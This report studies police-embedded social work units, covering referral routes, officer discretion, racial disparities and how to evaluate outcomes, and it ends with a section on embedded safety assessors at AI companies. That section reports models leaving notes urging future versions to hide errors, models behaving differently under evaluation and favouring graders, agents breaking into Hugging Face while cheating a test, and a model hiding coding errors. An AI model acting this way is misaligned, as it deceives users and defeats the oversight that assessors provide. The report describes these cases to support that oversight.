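Albany police made 53 diversions in 2017, 87 in 2018, 35 in 2019 and 32 in 2020 (Medina, 2021, *Albany arrest-diversion program favors fewer*). The programme counted 55 in 2021, and Albany LEAD later reported 26 for 2022. Albany LEAD's *2023 Annual Report* gives 52 people referred that year, only six of them through diversion before arrest, the original route. The other 46 came through prosecutors, public defenders, probation staff and other police referrals. The 2023 total was therefore close to the 2021 figure, although officers diverted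 far fewer people before arrest.

Figures on how many officers take part are rare, but Albany LEAD's *Annual Report* (2022) records that 40 officers took part in the 55 diversions in 2021. If the programme counted one officer per diversion, the ten most active officers made at most 25 of them, so referrals were less concentrated than in the invented department. Albany could lose a few of its most active officers without much damage to the programme. But participating officers averaged fewer than two diversions in the year, which is hardly enough practice to remember the procedure.

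Officer discretion also affects who gets help. Black adults made up 64 percent of the people arrested in Albany over the six years, but only 38 percent of those diverted. Vose-O'Neal compared decisions by the same officer, adjusting for differences between suspects, incidents and neighbourhoods, and found Black male suspects nearly six percentage points less likely to be diverted than white suspects, a large gap when the average diversion rate is 11 percent. Because the comparison is between decisions by the same officer, differences in where officers work or how often they refer people do not fully explain the disparity.

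The same kind of programme in New Haven, Connecticut, produced very few diversions. The city trained 32 officers in two districts. In the first eight months they made 590 arrests, of which 233 were eligible on the charge, and completed two diversions, according to the New Haven Independent's *Pilot Effort Fails. Who's To Blame?* Most of the trained officers can't have been involved in a diversion.

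To explain this, Joudrey, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Law Enforcement Assisted Diversion*, carried out 19 interviews with officers and health workers and three field observations. They identified the complicated diversion procedure as a barrier, along with officers' belief in punishment and low opinion of people with addictions. It helped if an officer already had a good long-term relationship with the person. Two of the authors had run the programme for the city, which gave them a reason to look for the fault elsewhere. The police chief, Otoniel Reyes, who also had an interest in the answer, blamed a shortage of money and the leniency of Connecticut's courts.

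The chief's explanation implies instead that diversions fail because people refuse the offer. If people know that the court will give them a small penalty or none, they have little reason to accept a case manager in exchange. One officer told the evaluators that everyone he approached had refused and taken the infraction. But an officer admitted to The New Journal (2018) that he and most of his colleagues rarely thought of using the programme. The newspaper's figures cover eligible arrests and completed diversions but not offers, so they fit either account. Training officers would help if they were forgetting to make the offer, but would do little if people were turning it down.

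LEAD officers can also make a *social referral*, sending someone to a case manager without charging them with a crime. During the New Haven pilot, the New Haven Independent reported that 43 people had joined this way, often on the recommendation of an officer or a resident, while only two had joined through diversion from arrest.

In North Carolina, consent varied with the type of referral. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice (2023), a research centre at Duke University, followed four LEAD programmes there from their start until September 2020. Officers made 242 referrals, and 121 people enrolled by completing an assessment and agreeing to share information. Of the people officers diverted from arrest, 79 percent enrolled, compared with 41 percent of those with a social referral. The threat of a charge probably explains much of the difference, because officers could reinstate the charge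 if a diverted person did not complete the assessment within 14 days.

Referrals were few at all four sites, from about one to three a month. Some of the programmes' partners said only a handful of officers referred anyone, though the evaluation gives no counts by officer. The officers who had made referrals considered the process quick, and one compared it to a traffic stop. Others in North Carolina had never received training in the programme or had forgotten about it. Officers in New Haven had found their referral process complicated, so the effort required seems to depend on local procedure.

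People were also more likely to enrol if they were referred during the case managers' office hours. In three departments with detailed records, 47 of 78 people referred between nine and five enrolled (60 percent), compared with 23 of 54 referred at other times (43 percent). The evaluation's text mistakenly gives a much wider gap, 67 percent against 33, but those figures are the shares of enrolled people who were referred during and outside office hours. The corrected gap is still large enough to matter. The Catawba programme tried to avoid it by having a case manager, or a mobile crisis team after hours, meet the officer and the person at the scene. It had the most referrals of the four sites, and 59 percent of the people referred there enrolled. However, its officers also attributed their success to a strong tradition of community policing, so the meetings at the scene may explain only part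 of the result.

### Four routes to a unit

Cases can also reach the unit without patrol officers choosing them. A department can program its records system to refer cases, ask call handlers to pick them out, or let the unit search police records itself.

| Route | Gatekeeper | What resistance can do | Consent | Privacy | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer discretion | The officer at the scene | Make no offer, which leaves no trace | The officer asks in person, sometimes with arrest as the alternative | The unit learns mainly about people who have agreed | Officers explain the offer and fill in the form |
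| Automatic referral from a record | Whoever writes the rule, and the officers who complete the record | Miscode the incident or leave a field blank | The unit asks later, by phone or at the door | The unit gets names before anyone has agreed | Officers do almost nothing extra, and the unit handles many referrals |
| Selection by call handlers | The call handler | Grade a call as minor or fail to flag it | The question may have to wait until the caller is safe | The unit may hear intimate details during the emergency | Handlers decide under time pressure, and the unit needs staff at all hours |
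| The unit's own search | Whoever grants the unit's login and limits what it shows | Delay the login or hide useful fields | The unit approaches people who do not know that it has read about them | The unit reads about many people who will never be clients | The unit does all the searching but can stop when it is full |

People other than the officer can also influence who enters a programme. In Albany, the complainant must agree to the diversion and decline to press charges, so a shopkeeper who wants a prosecution can keep the hungry man in the example out of the programme. Three of the North Carolina programmes let relatives, other participants and members of the public suggest people, though an officer still had to meet the person and complete the referral. Staff said these suggestions brought in people officers were not looking for and, at one site, made it easier to include more Black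 people.

Wilmington, North Carolina, came closest to automatic referral. It required officers to refer every eligible person they met immediately after an overdose. Only 31 percent of its referrals led to enrolment, the lowest share of the four sites. Wilmington also averaged only 1.7 referrals a month, compared with 3.2 in Catawba, where officers could choose whether to refer. The evaluation does not count the overdoses that officers attended, so the requirement may have applied to few people or officers may have ignored it. An order to refer still relies on each officer to carry it out, unlike a computer system that sends the case as soon as the report is filed.

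An officer can still prevent an automatic referral by writing "disturbance" where the report should mention mental illness. But the report remains in the system, and a supervisor can later compare it with the recording of the call. When referral is left to officers' discretion, an officer who never mentions a case to the unit leaves no such evidence. This makes automatic referral attractive to a unit that expects resistance, but it intrudes on the privacy of the people in the records. They may have called the police about a burglary and not expected a social worker to learn about their medication. A department could reduce the intrusion by sending the unit only an incident number and a broad category, and releasing the name once the person agrees. Referral would then depend again on someone at the department, who would have to ask for that agreement.

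Call handlers hear about an emergency before any officer reaches it, so they can bring the unit in earliest, but they miss incidents that do not begin with a call. In the North Carolina departments, 34 of the 119 referrals with a known origin came from routine patrol, a traffic stop or a person who approached an officer. A unit that relied only on call handlers would probably not have heard about most of those people.

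A unit that searches for its own cases depends least on officers' goodwill. The crisis teams in Indianapolis listened to police radio and sent themselves to most of the calls they attended. Searching old records is slower but can reveal a pattern that no single officer has seen, such as five calls from one address in a month. *The relationship between police contacts for drug use-related crime and future arrests*, a study of an addiction programme in Madison, Wisconsin, shows that the records can support such a search. A designated police officer went through a year of emergency call logs about opioid overdoses and identified eligible people, though to assemble a group for research rather than to refer anyone. If a department adopted that arrangement for referrals, the designated officer would control which cases reached the unit.

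How cases reach a unit should depend on how much capacity it has. Under automatic referral, new cases keep arriving even when every social worker is busy, whereas a unit that finds its own cases can take the ten most urgent and leave the rest. A department might therefore let the unit find most cases itself and reserve automatic referral for a few serious categories, such as a second overdose within a month.

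### Domestic abuse specialists in police control rooms

England has placed outside staff where calls to the police come in. In August 2018, Raneem Oudeh's former husband murdered her and her mother, Khaola Saleem, in the West Midlands. The police had already received 13 reports of concern for her safety. She rang 999, the emergency number, four times that night, and the police failed to respond in time, according to the Hampshire Police and Crime Commissioner. The police had a record of the danger she was in but failed to assess it and act on it properly.

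The government's response, known as Raneem's Law, places domestic abuse specialists in control rooms. Despite its name, it began as a funded scheme, piloted from February 2025 in five forces: West Midlands, Northumbria, Northamptonshire, Bedfordshire and Humberside. The government also promised statutory guidance. In June 2026 it announced that 12 more forces would join, including two in Wales, and it has committed to reaching every force in England and Wales by 2029, according to Police Professional's *Domestic abuse specialists join 12 more force control rooms* (2026).

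The specialists fit the definition of an embedded unit, although their employers differ. Eastern Eye reported that women's aid charities would supply staff for the first five forces, with £2.2 million for the first phase, an average of £440,000 per force. Hampshire's specialists come from the charity Stop Domestic Abuse. Those in Northamptonshire work for the office of the police, fire and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force.

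Their powers appear to be mainly advisory. Police Professional says they oversee how the control room assesses and manages calls, but their specific tasks are to advise call handlers and officers on their way to an incident, review risk assessments, help train staff, and make sure victims are promptly referred to specialist services. These tasks do not include sending a patrol car or overruling a handler's grading, so a specialist who thinks a handler has underrated the danger of a call has to persuade someone who can change the grading.

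Descriptions of the job also differ. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the minister Natalie Fleet spoke of a specialist "ready to take those calls". A specialist who answered calls would decide which of them needed attention, while one who advises depends on a busy handler to notice abuse in a call that may come in as a noise complaint. The scheme reduces that dependence by having specialists review past decisions, so they can find cases that handlers missed, though perhaps hours later. *First domestic abuse specialists embedded in 999 control rooms under Raneem’s Law* (Jacques, 2025) includes identifying missed opportunities to protect victims among their duties.

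A specialist can take that second look only while on duty. After the pilot, the Northamptonshire Police, Fire and Crime Commissioner doubled the number of specialists and extended their cover from five days a week to seven, during peak hours. In another pilot area, Neighbourhood Alert's *Focused support embedded at first contact* mentions a single specialist adviser in the control room. One person cannot cover every shift, so the handlers there work without an adviser for much of the week.

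Consent is also harder to handle in a control room than in a shoplifting case. A caller may have her abuser in the next room, and a message from a support service could put her at risk if he reads it. The specialist may have to give advice through the handler first and ask about a referral once the caller can speak safely. By then, charity staff may have learned a lot about someone who has not agreed to see them. The danger to the caller can justify this, but the charity needs clear rules on what information it may keep if she declines.

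Early reports from the participating forces describe more confident call handlers, earlier identification of high-risk cases and faster protective measures, but Police Professional gives no figures for these. Greater confidence among call handlers does not necessarily mean that more victims reach a service. Freedom Charity, which campaigns against forced marriage and other abuse, wants people to use published evidence to judge the scheme's long-term impact as more evaluation appears. Forces that seek the scheme out may also be more willing hosts than those that have to join by 2029. Nottinghamshire Police and Crime Commissioner's *Victims of domestic abuse in Notts to receive enhanced 999 support* (2026) attributes the force's place in the second phase to a successful funding application. It would help to know how many cases handlers flagged themselves, how many the specialists added on review,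 and how many of those victims accepted help.

### Low need or low referral

A unit that receives few cases may be in a quiet district or in one where officers do not refer. The way to tell is to count eligible incidents separately from referrals, and then divide referrals by eligible incidents for each shift, team and officer. These figures are again invented:

| Shift | Eligible incidents | Referrals | Share referred |
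|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 120 | 36 | 30% |
| Evening | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| Night | 20 | 6 | 30% |

The night shift sends the fewest cases because its officers meet fewer eligible people. They refer at the same rate as the day shift. The evening shift has the most eligible incidents but the lowest referral rate. If the department looked only at the number of referrals, it would probably send the trainer to the night shift rather than the evening shift.

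The next step is to divide the evening shift's referrals by team and then by officer. If all the teams have low rates, the cause may be something they share, such as a case manager who leaves at five. If one team has a low rate, its sergeant may be discouraging referrals or may never have heard of the unit. If one officer makes 11 of the 12 referrals, the shift's referral rate depends almost entirely on him. Vose-O'Neal found that Albany officers were more likely to refer on weekdays, and in the afternoon or evening. A department with that pattern should check the unit's opening hours before blaming weekend officers.

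Referral rates for individual officers are hard to interpret because the numbers are small. Suppose an officer refers one eligible case in ten, close to the Albany average. If he meets five such cases in a year, he has a 59 percent chance of referring nobody (0.9 to the fifth power). With 30 eligible cases, the chance is only about 4 percent. A supervisor can reasonably ask an officer with 30 cases and no referrals for an explanation, but should wait for more data on an officer with five. Publishing a league table of officers would be riskier still, because officers could raise their referral rates by referring people who have no interest in help, which would lower the consent rate.

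The count of eligible incidents can also mislead. New Haven's 233 arrests were eligible on the charge alone, which does not show whether the person had an addiction or wanted treatment. In North Carolina, some officers said they had made few or no referrals because they rarely met anyone who qualified, and others complained that the rules excluded people on probation or with a criminal record. If those officers were right, a count based on charges would overstate how often they failed to refer eligible people. A member of the unit and a supervisor could read a random sample of, say, 50 reports together and decide which cases qualified. They would also find incidents that officers had miscoded.

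A department can find out why officers do not refer people by asking for a reason each time. Albany LEAD's *Data Report Appendix* lists eight reasons for making an arrest instead of a diversion. Several concern eligibility, including the type of offence, a disqualifying criminal history and domestic violence. Another is that drugs, mental health or poverty did not drive the behaviour, which is a judgement about whether the case belongs in the programme. An officer can also choose "discretion", or record that the victim declined or that the arrested person was uncooperative. The list has no entry for an officer who forgot about the programme, or for a person who heard the offer and turned it down. New Haven's evaluators needed both figures, and two more boxes on a form would have supplied them, although some officers might not have admitted that they forgot.

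Changes in referral numbers over time can also help show whether eligible people are being missed. The University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research found that LEAD referrals in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, rose particularly after the programme hired a manager. The hiring is unlikely to have increased addiction or poverty, so at least some eligible people were probably there before. In Albany, diversions fell from 87 in 2018 to 35 in 2019 after a new police chief arrived, and critics blamed a loss of commitment. They may be right, but the number of eligible arrests could also have fallen.

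Albany's partners could not check at the time, because the police held the figures. The partners had agreed on a monthly report, but the programme's community team received no data from January 2018 to August 2019, according to Medina. A city council member on the team called this "no-data hell". At a public meeting in September 2020, a police officer said that officers had made several diversions in August, but the programme's data showed none. Figures that the police released for that summer quarter show that officers diverted nine of the 121 Black and white residents who were arrested and eligible.

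## What embedded police units achieve

If a police social worker has 70 open cases, officers are sending her people and many of them agree to see her. But a police chief deciding whether to keep paying for the post needs to know what would have happened to those people without her, which can't be worked out from the number of cases.

Davis, Norris and colleagues came close to measuring what embedded units achieve, but the crisis team they studied works separately from the police. The team's availability when a call came in was partly a matter of chance, so they could estimate the effect of each additional response. Most of the additional responses were to calls that nobody would otherwise have answered, and they had no effect on arrests. The researchers took this as a sign that the programme was already large enough to reach the most urgent cases. Callers may still value the response, but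 expanding such a team would probably increase its caseload without reducing arrests.

### Who becomes a client

The simplest way to evaluate a unit is to compare its clients' police contacts before and after referral. *Evaluating liaison and diversion schemes* (2017) made this comparison using three months of operational data from Cornwall, England, where a Liaison and Diversion service identifies vulnerable people who come into contact with the justice system and refers them to health care or other support. People's contact with the police, as victims or suspects, fell significantly after the service intervened. The service may have caused that fall, but contacts can fall just as much when a unit achieves nothing, because of how people become its clients.

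The unit in this invented example has no effect on anyone.

| Group | Police contacts per person, six months before | Six months after | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People referred during a bad spell | 6 | 4 | −33% |
| First-time minor offenders | 1 | 0.1 | −90% |
| People who accept help | 3 | 2 | −33% |
| People who refuse help | 3 | 4 | +33% |

Each person in the first row is equally likely to have a bad half-year, with six contacts, or a quiet one, with two. Officers refer people during a bad half-year because that is when those people cause enough trouble to be noticed. The next half-year is as likely to be quiet as bad, so contacts fall to an average of four. Statisticians call this fall *regression to the mean*.

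The unit looks even better when officers refer the easiest cases. Every first-time offender in the second row had one contact beforehand, the one that led to the referral, and only one in ten has another afterwards.

In the last two rows, equal numbers of people accept and refuse, and the average across both groups stays at three. Those who accept may already have decided to stop drinking, or may have a relative who drives them to appointments. An evaluator who tracks only those who accept will credit the unit with a one-third fall that would have happened anyway.

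Selection can also hide a benefit. If officers refer people whose illness is getting worse, police contacts may rise after referral even if contacts would have risen more without the social worker.

A fairer comparison sets everyone to whom the unit offered help, whether or not they accepted, against similar people who received no offer. The measured effect is then smaller. If the unit in the example halved contacts among those who accepted, from 2 to 1, the average for everyone offered help would fall from 3 to 2.5, or about 17 percent. An evaluator needs many more people to distinguish a fall of that size from chance.

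### Two studies of the Indianapolis teams

Researchers evaluated the Indianapolis crisis teams twice, and the two studies show how much selection can affect the results. *Evaluation of a Police–Mental Health Co-response Team Relative to Traditional Police Response* compared 313 of the teams' responses during the 2017 pilot with 315 ordinary police responses in another district. For each person the teams saw, the researchers looked for a similar call within two days that involved someone of the same race and sex and a similar age. They then used statistical weighting to reduce the remaining differences between the groups.

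About 5 percent of the people the teams saw were in jail within 24 hours, compared with 9 percent of those who met ordinary police. The difference was largest among Black people, at 3 percent compared with 15 percent, but that comparison was exploratory and unweighted. Jail bookings over the following year did not differ overall, but 46 percent of the teams' group had at least one contact with the ambulance service, compared with 32 percent of the other group.

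People seen by the teams were less likely to spend that night in jail but more likely to need an ambulance later. The researchers suspected selection bias, because the teams chose most of their own calls and may have gone to people they already knew as frequent users of emergency services. Eric Grommon, one of the evaluators, recalled in RTI International's *Just Evaluating A Co-Response Program In Indianapolis* (2024) that team members asked whether a trial would stop their regular Tuesday visits to the same address. Someone a crisis team visits every week will probably need an ambulance more often than other people of the same age, regardless of who answers the call.

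*Police-mental health co-response versus police-as-usual response to behavioral health emergencies* (Lowder, Grommon and colleagues, 2024) reported the first randomised controlled trial of a co-response team. The trial ran in one of the city's six police districts from January 2020 to March 2021, on weekdays between 10 am and 5 pm. The team had one officer and one clinician, without the paramedic who had been part of the pilot team. A researcher listened to the police radio for agreed phrases that indicated a mental health crisis, used an app to assign each call at random, and told the team whether to attend.

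Lowder and colleagues randomised 686 calls, and their final analysis covered 211 co-responses and 224 ordinary police responses. The main outcome was contact with the ambulance service within 12 months, which the city and its health partners had chosen because ambulance runs are expensive. The odds of having any contact were 1.26 times as high in the co-response group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.88. The number of contacts was 0.85 times as high, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.37. Both intervals include 1, so neither difference was statistically significant. The study also found no significant differences in jail bookings, outpatient visits or emergency department visits.

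If 40 percent of people would have had an ambulance contact after an ordinary police response, the trial's interval would put the figure after a co-response between about 36 and 56 percent. A large fall in that share is therefore unlikely. The effect on the total number of ambulance contacts is much less certain, with an interval from 48 percent fewer to 37 percent more.

Lowder and colleagues suggest that teams like this one may unintentionally encourage people to use emergency services. The pilot results suggested an increase in use, but the trial gives the idea little support because its results are also compatible with no effect or a small reduction.

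More than a third of the trial's randomised calls dropped out before the final analysis. Losses were similar in both groups, which is reassuring, but the reasons for them could have differed. The pandemic began soon after the trial did, and the team went from round-the-clock cover to weekday hours. Evan Lowder said in the RTI International interview that the study was somewhat too small and the effects smaller than the researchers had planned for. She also said they had not measured short-term outcomes, such as how people felt the team had treated them. No trial has therefore tested the pilot's most encouraging result, fewer people in jail within 24 hours.

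### Psychiatric detentions in California and Texas

The best evidence of a benefit concerns involuntary psychiatric detention, in which police have someone held for care without consent. From December 2021, San Mateo County, California, placed one clinician from the nonprofit StarVista in each of four police departments. Dee and Pyne (2024), in *San Mateo County, California Community Wellness and Crisis Response Team*, registered their hypotheses and methods before analysing any data, which left them less room to pick the most flattering result.

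They first compared 26 police areas that had the programme with 22 that did not, from January 2019 to June 2023. This method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. It is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the programme. Detentions fell by an estimated 16 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 27 percent, calculated from the standard error. Calls that dispatchers classed as mental health calls fell by 17 percent, but the broader total, which included welfare checks and disturbances, did not change measurably.

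Arrests also appeared to fall, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Arrest trends in the two groups of areas already differed before the programme began, so the comparison would not be reliable even with more data.

Dee and Pyne then looked at 4,117 individual calls that a dispatcher or officer in three of the cities had judged relevant for a clinician. A clinician attended 29 percent of them. Attendance lowered the probability of a detention by 8 to 12 percentage points, after adjustment for city, month, weekday and hour. The adjustment matters because most of the missed calls came in the evening, at night or at weekends, when clinicians were off duty and callers may have been in a different state. The effect disappeared in the strictest version of the analysis, but that version kept only 621 calls and 69 detentions.

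The comparison of areas suggests 333 fewer detentions over two years in the four cities, or roughly one fewer for every four or five calls a clinician attended, while the analysis of individual calls suggests one fewer for every nine to 13. Dee and Pyne argue that the estimates differ because clinicians also prevented later crises. They may be right, but the difference could also be due to chance, because the lower end of the interval for the comparison of areas would mean only about 80 fewer detentions.

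Evidence from Texas points the same way, although the clinicians there worked in a 911 call centre rather than a police station. *Transferring 911 Calls To Behavioral Health Workers Reduces Emergency Detentions, Arrests* compares 16,264 calls that the centre transferred to clinicians over five years with 4,365 similar calls that it could not transfer because no clinician was free. Of the transferred calls, 2.4 percent ended in detention, compared with 4.8 percent of the others. After adjustment for time and place, transferred calls were 43 percent less likely to end in detention and 35 percent less likely to end in arrest. According to Psychiatric News' *Diverting 911 Calls to Behavioral Health Workers Reduces Arrests*, the transfers prevented hundreds of detentions and arrests. The comparison is better than most because the two groups differed in whether a clinician was free, not in an officer's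 opinion of the caller. However, clinicians are most likely to be busy when everyone else is too, which could affect what officers do at the scene.

Other places have had less success. *A systematic review of co-responder models of police mental health 'street' triage* found that psychiatric hospitalisation fell in some studies and rose in three others. In Canada, the University of the Fraser Valley (2025) found that teams intended to reduce detentions under the Mental Health Act often met people only after police had detained them, too late to prevent the detention, though a clinician may still be helpful at that point.

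Fewer detentions are good only if the people who stay at home are safe there. Dee and Pyne measured calls, offences, arrests and detentions, none of which would reliably reveal an injury or a suicide. The fall in mental health calls is mildly reassuring, since a rise in untreated crises would probably have led to more calls.

### When more reports may be good news

After an incident of family abuse, some American police forces send a second responder team, typically an officer and a victim advocate, back to the home. The team tells the victim about services and legal options, and warns the abuser of the consequences if the abuse continues. *Effects of Second Responder Programs on Repeat Incidents of Family Abuse* (2008), a Campbell review, pooled ten American studies and found no effect on repeat abuse as victims described it in surveys. It also found that victims who had received a visit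 were more likely to report repeat incidents to the police. At least five other evaluations, dating from 2004 to 2019, are not included in the pooled result.

The number of incidents in police records is the number that happened multiplied by the share that someone reported:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share reported

Police records alone cannot show whether abuse has risen or fallen, because the share of incidents that victims report may also change. Suppose a group of households has 100 incidents a year and victims report 40 percent of them, so police record 40. After the visits, police record 48. If victims still report 40 percent, there were 120 incidents and abuse has increased. If they now trust the police enough to report 60 percent, there were 80 incidents and abuse has fallen by a fifth.

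The surveys can separate these explanations because they ask victims about abuse whether or not they called the police. In the pooled evidence, abuse did not measurably change and reporting rose, which fits greater trust in the police better than more violence. But a victim who still lives with her abuser may not answer the phone, or may say that everything is fine because he is listening. The visits may also make victims more willing to describe abuse to an interviewer, which would hide a real fall in abuse.

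A police force that judged a second responder unit only by repeat calls might close it for increasing the reporting of abuse, which is useful. But more reporting is worth much less if the police don't act on the reports, and an unchanged level of abuse is disappointing for a programme meant to reduce it.

### Courts and custody in England

Liaison and Diversion, the service in the Cornwall study, works on a much larger scale than the American programmes. In 2014, NHS England launched a national model that puts health staff in police custody suites and courts around the clock. RAND's *Findings from the national evaluation of Liaison and Diversion services in England* lists better access to care and less reoffending among the model's aims. The evaluation covered 27 sites and examined health service use, reconviction, diversion from prosecution or custody, and the speed of court cases.

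RAND's *Evaluation of Liaison and Diversion services in England* reports as its main finding that people's likelihood of a custodial sentence halved. If 40 percent would otherwise have gone to prison, that means 20 fewer people in every 100, but if 4 percent would have, it means only 2 fewer. The finding also concerns court decisions rather than defendants' later behaviour. A magistrate who learns that a defendant has a learning disability may choose a community sentence, which achieves one of the programme's aims whatever the defendant does afterwards. Selection may also bias the result, because a magistrate may consider a defendant who agreed to see a nurse a better prospect than one who refused.

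A pilot for young people ran from 2009 to 2011. The University of Liverpool's *Evaluation of the Youth Justice Liaison and Diversion (YJLD) pilot scheme* found some improvement in mental health but no significant reduction in reoffending.

### Why a programme may show no effect

A unit may produce disappointing results because the idea behind it is wrong, because too few cases arrived, because staff spent their time on police work, or because they had nowhere to send people. A chief would respond differently to each explanation, so it matters which ones the data can rule out.

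A shortage of cases dilutes the measured effect most when researchers study a whole area. If clinicians attend 29 percent of eligible calls, as in San Mateo, and prevent four in ten detentions at those calls, detentions across all eligible calls fall by only about 12 percent. The Indianapolis trial compared individual calls, so having few of them made its estimates less precise but did not dilute the effect. A shortage of cases also cannot easily explain the second responder result, because the visits changed what victims reported.

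None of the outcome data can show whether embedded staff were doing police work. A jail record would be the same whether the clinician spent the call talking to the person in crisis or watching a door for the officer. To find out what staff did, researchers would need a log of tasks or an observer riding along.

The Indianapolis trial is more informative about services. If the team had been getting many more people into treatment, outpatient visits should have risen, but the researchers found no difference. The team apparently did not deliver much more treatment, so the trial provides little evidence about whether treatment prevents later crises. Perhaps there were no places, as participants in the pilot told Bailey and colleagues, or people declined the offer or did not attend. A record of refusals and waiting lists would distinguish between these explanations.

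The pilot's follow-up unit contacted people within 48 hours of a crisis to help them into treatment, but those who received follow-up later had more ambulance contacts than the ordinary police group without follow-up. Selection probably explains some of this, because police referred everyone they had sent to hospital for an emergency detention to this unit, and those people were presumably among the most ill.

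In the youth pilot in England, some young people's mental health improved, so help must have reached them, but reoffending did not fall significantly. This pilot comes closest to showing a failure of the idea itself rather than its delivery. The link between poor mental health and offending may be weaker than the scheme assumed, or the improvement may have been too small to reduce reoffending.

When an outcome is already rare, there is little room to reduce it. Only about 3 percent of the eligible calls in San Mateo ended in arrest. A team that prevented a third of those arrests would prevent one arrest per hundred calls, and a study would need several thousand calls to detect that difference.

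New research may help with some of this, but probably not soon. According to the 2025 plan for a Campbell review of co-response, *Co‐Responding Police‐Mental Health Programs and the Impact on Justice and Social Service*, most of the evidence the review finds will probably be quasi-experimental, meaning that researchers compare groups without randomly assigning people to them.

### What a unit should publish

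Studies of co-response usually measure hospitalisation, arrests and jail bookings, and often safety, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Co-Response Programs* (2026). Outsiders cannot interpret those outcomes without knowing who the unit reached and what its staff did. They could reasonably judge a unit from six measures, published every year with the underlying counts.

| Measure | What an outsider can check |
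|---|---|
| Eligible incidents, referrals, people who consented and people the unit reached | Whether a small caseload reflects low need, low referral or refusal |
| Eligible calls the unit missed because nobody was free, and how they ended | What happens to similar people without the unit |
| Whether staff arrived before any arrest or detention, and their hours on police tasks | Whether staff had a chance to do their own job |
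| First appointments kept within 30 days, with reasons for the rest | Whether services existed and people used them |
| Repeat calls, arrests, detentions and ambulance contacts over 12 months for everyone referred, including those who refused | Whether later crises became less common, without counting only the willing |
| Deaths, serious injuries, and people's own accounts of abuse and of how the unit treated them | Whether people were safer and better treated, whatever they told the police |

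Departments tend to overlook the calls an embedded unit misses, because nobody from the unit is there to record them. In San Mateo County, Daly City recorded only the calls that a clinician attended, so Dee and Pyne had to leave the city out of their analysis of individual calls.

People's own accounts are the most expensive to collect because someone outside both the unit and the police should do the interviews. The unit should publish the response rate along with the answers. These accounts also describe help that no other record contains. A CalMatters (2025) article on the California research described a client who was having trouble bathing. A worker brought her a spray to freshen her hair, and she said it felt fresh.

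## How AI developers set the scope and access of embedded assessors

An embedded assessor at an AI company depends on the company to open its records, much as a police social worker depends on officers to send her cases. The assessor and the company negotiate most of what she will see before she arrives. Their agreement sets the *scope*, meaning the questions, models, records and dates that the assessment covers. Many assessors want *employee-level access*, meaning access to systems, documents and colleagues comparable to that of an employee doing similar work. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised something close to it. By December, OpenAI and one of its assessors were arguing in public about how much of the company's work the assessor could examine.

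### What a test of the finished model misses

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then begin *post-training*, which teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Much of this is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Company staff may then use the model for their own work before anyone outside the company can.

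Until recently, developers called in outside reviewers only after post-training and shortly before launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of its most advanced models that confirm or add evidence to claims about their abilities and safeguards. This definition does not require evaluators to see training records.

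Some problems appear only in training records. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI published this finding itself. A tester who has only the finished model can check whether it hides errors, but she won't see the notes. If the model passes her check, she can't tell whether later training removed the habit or only made it harder to detect.

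Models may also recognise a test. Apollo Research, a lab that looks for covert misbehaviour in models, had studied this with OpenAI before placing anyone inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports from this joint work that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation or oversight, and that as reinforcement learning proceeds they can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for.

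OpenAI accepted much of this in a post of 3 December. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), the company acknowledged that fixed tests cover only known risks in chosen environments, and that models can spot test patterns and adjust their answers to score higher. Tests can also understate how well a model behaves. In a recent OpenAI study, models that reasoned more about how graders would judge them obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

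In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, said it is very hard to learn much from test results about settings that were not tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results vary more when evaluators test several models working together than when they test one.

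The incident that did most to change opinion occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including some at Apollo, think outside observers stationed in the company to follow its safety tests could have prevented the break-in. That is hard to know, because an observer reading the logs might have been no faster than OpenAI's staff. By the company's account, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and its staff, who had every record, needed until 20 July to conclude that its agents were probably responsible. An observer could have done more good before the test began, by asking how well OpenAI had isolated it.

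Apollo argues that embedded assessors should be involved early and should also get all the data, logs and documentation that bear on a question, even where the developer would rather hide something unfavourable. John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, another AI safety group, gave an example of why this access matters. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, outsiders need the training data to learn whether the developer trained it to do well on that test. If so, the result is much weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

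### What each kind of access can establish

| Access to | What an assessor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model | How it responds in situations she thought of | Whether it behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test |
| The model's raw written reasoning | Whether it wrote about deceiving the user or about the test | Whether the writing covers everything that influenced the answer |
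| Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training | When a behaviour first appeared | Why it appeared |
| Training data and the grader's scores | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | Whether it occurs in real work |
| Records of internal use and alerts from monitoring systems | Whether it has occurred in real work | What the monitors missed, unless she can search the raw records |
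| Source code and computing infrastructure | Whether the behaviour changes when she reruns or alters part of the training | What nobody recorded, which she can learn only from staff |

Suppose an assessor finds that a finished model hides its own coding errors in 4 percent of her tests. If she can access only the finished model, she can report little beyond that figure. With the training checkpoints, she might find that the rate was close to zero until the last month of reinforcement learning. The grader's scores from that month might show that it gave full marks to programs that failed silently. She could then tell the developer what to repair and ask whether the same grader had scored other models.

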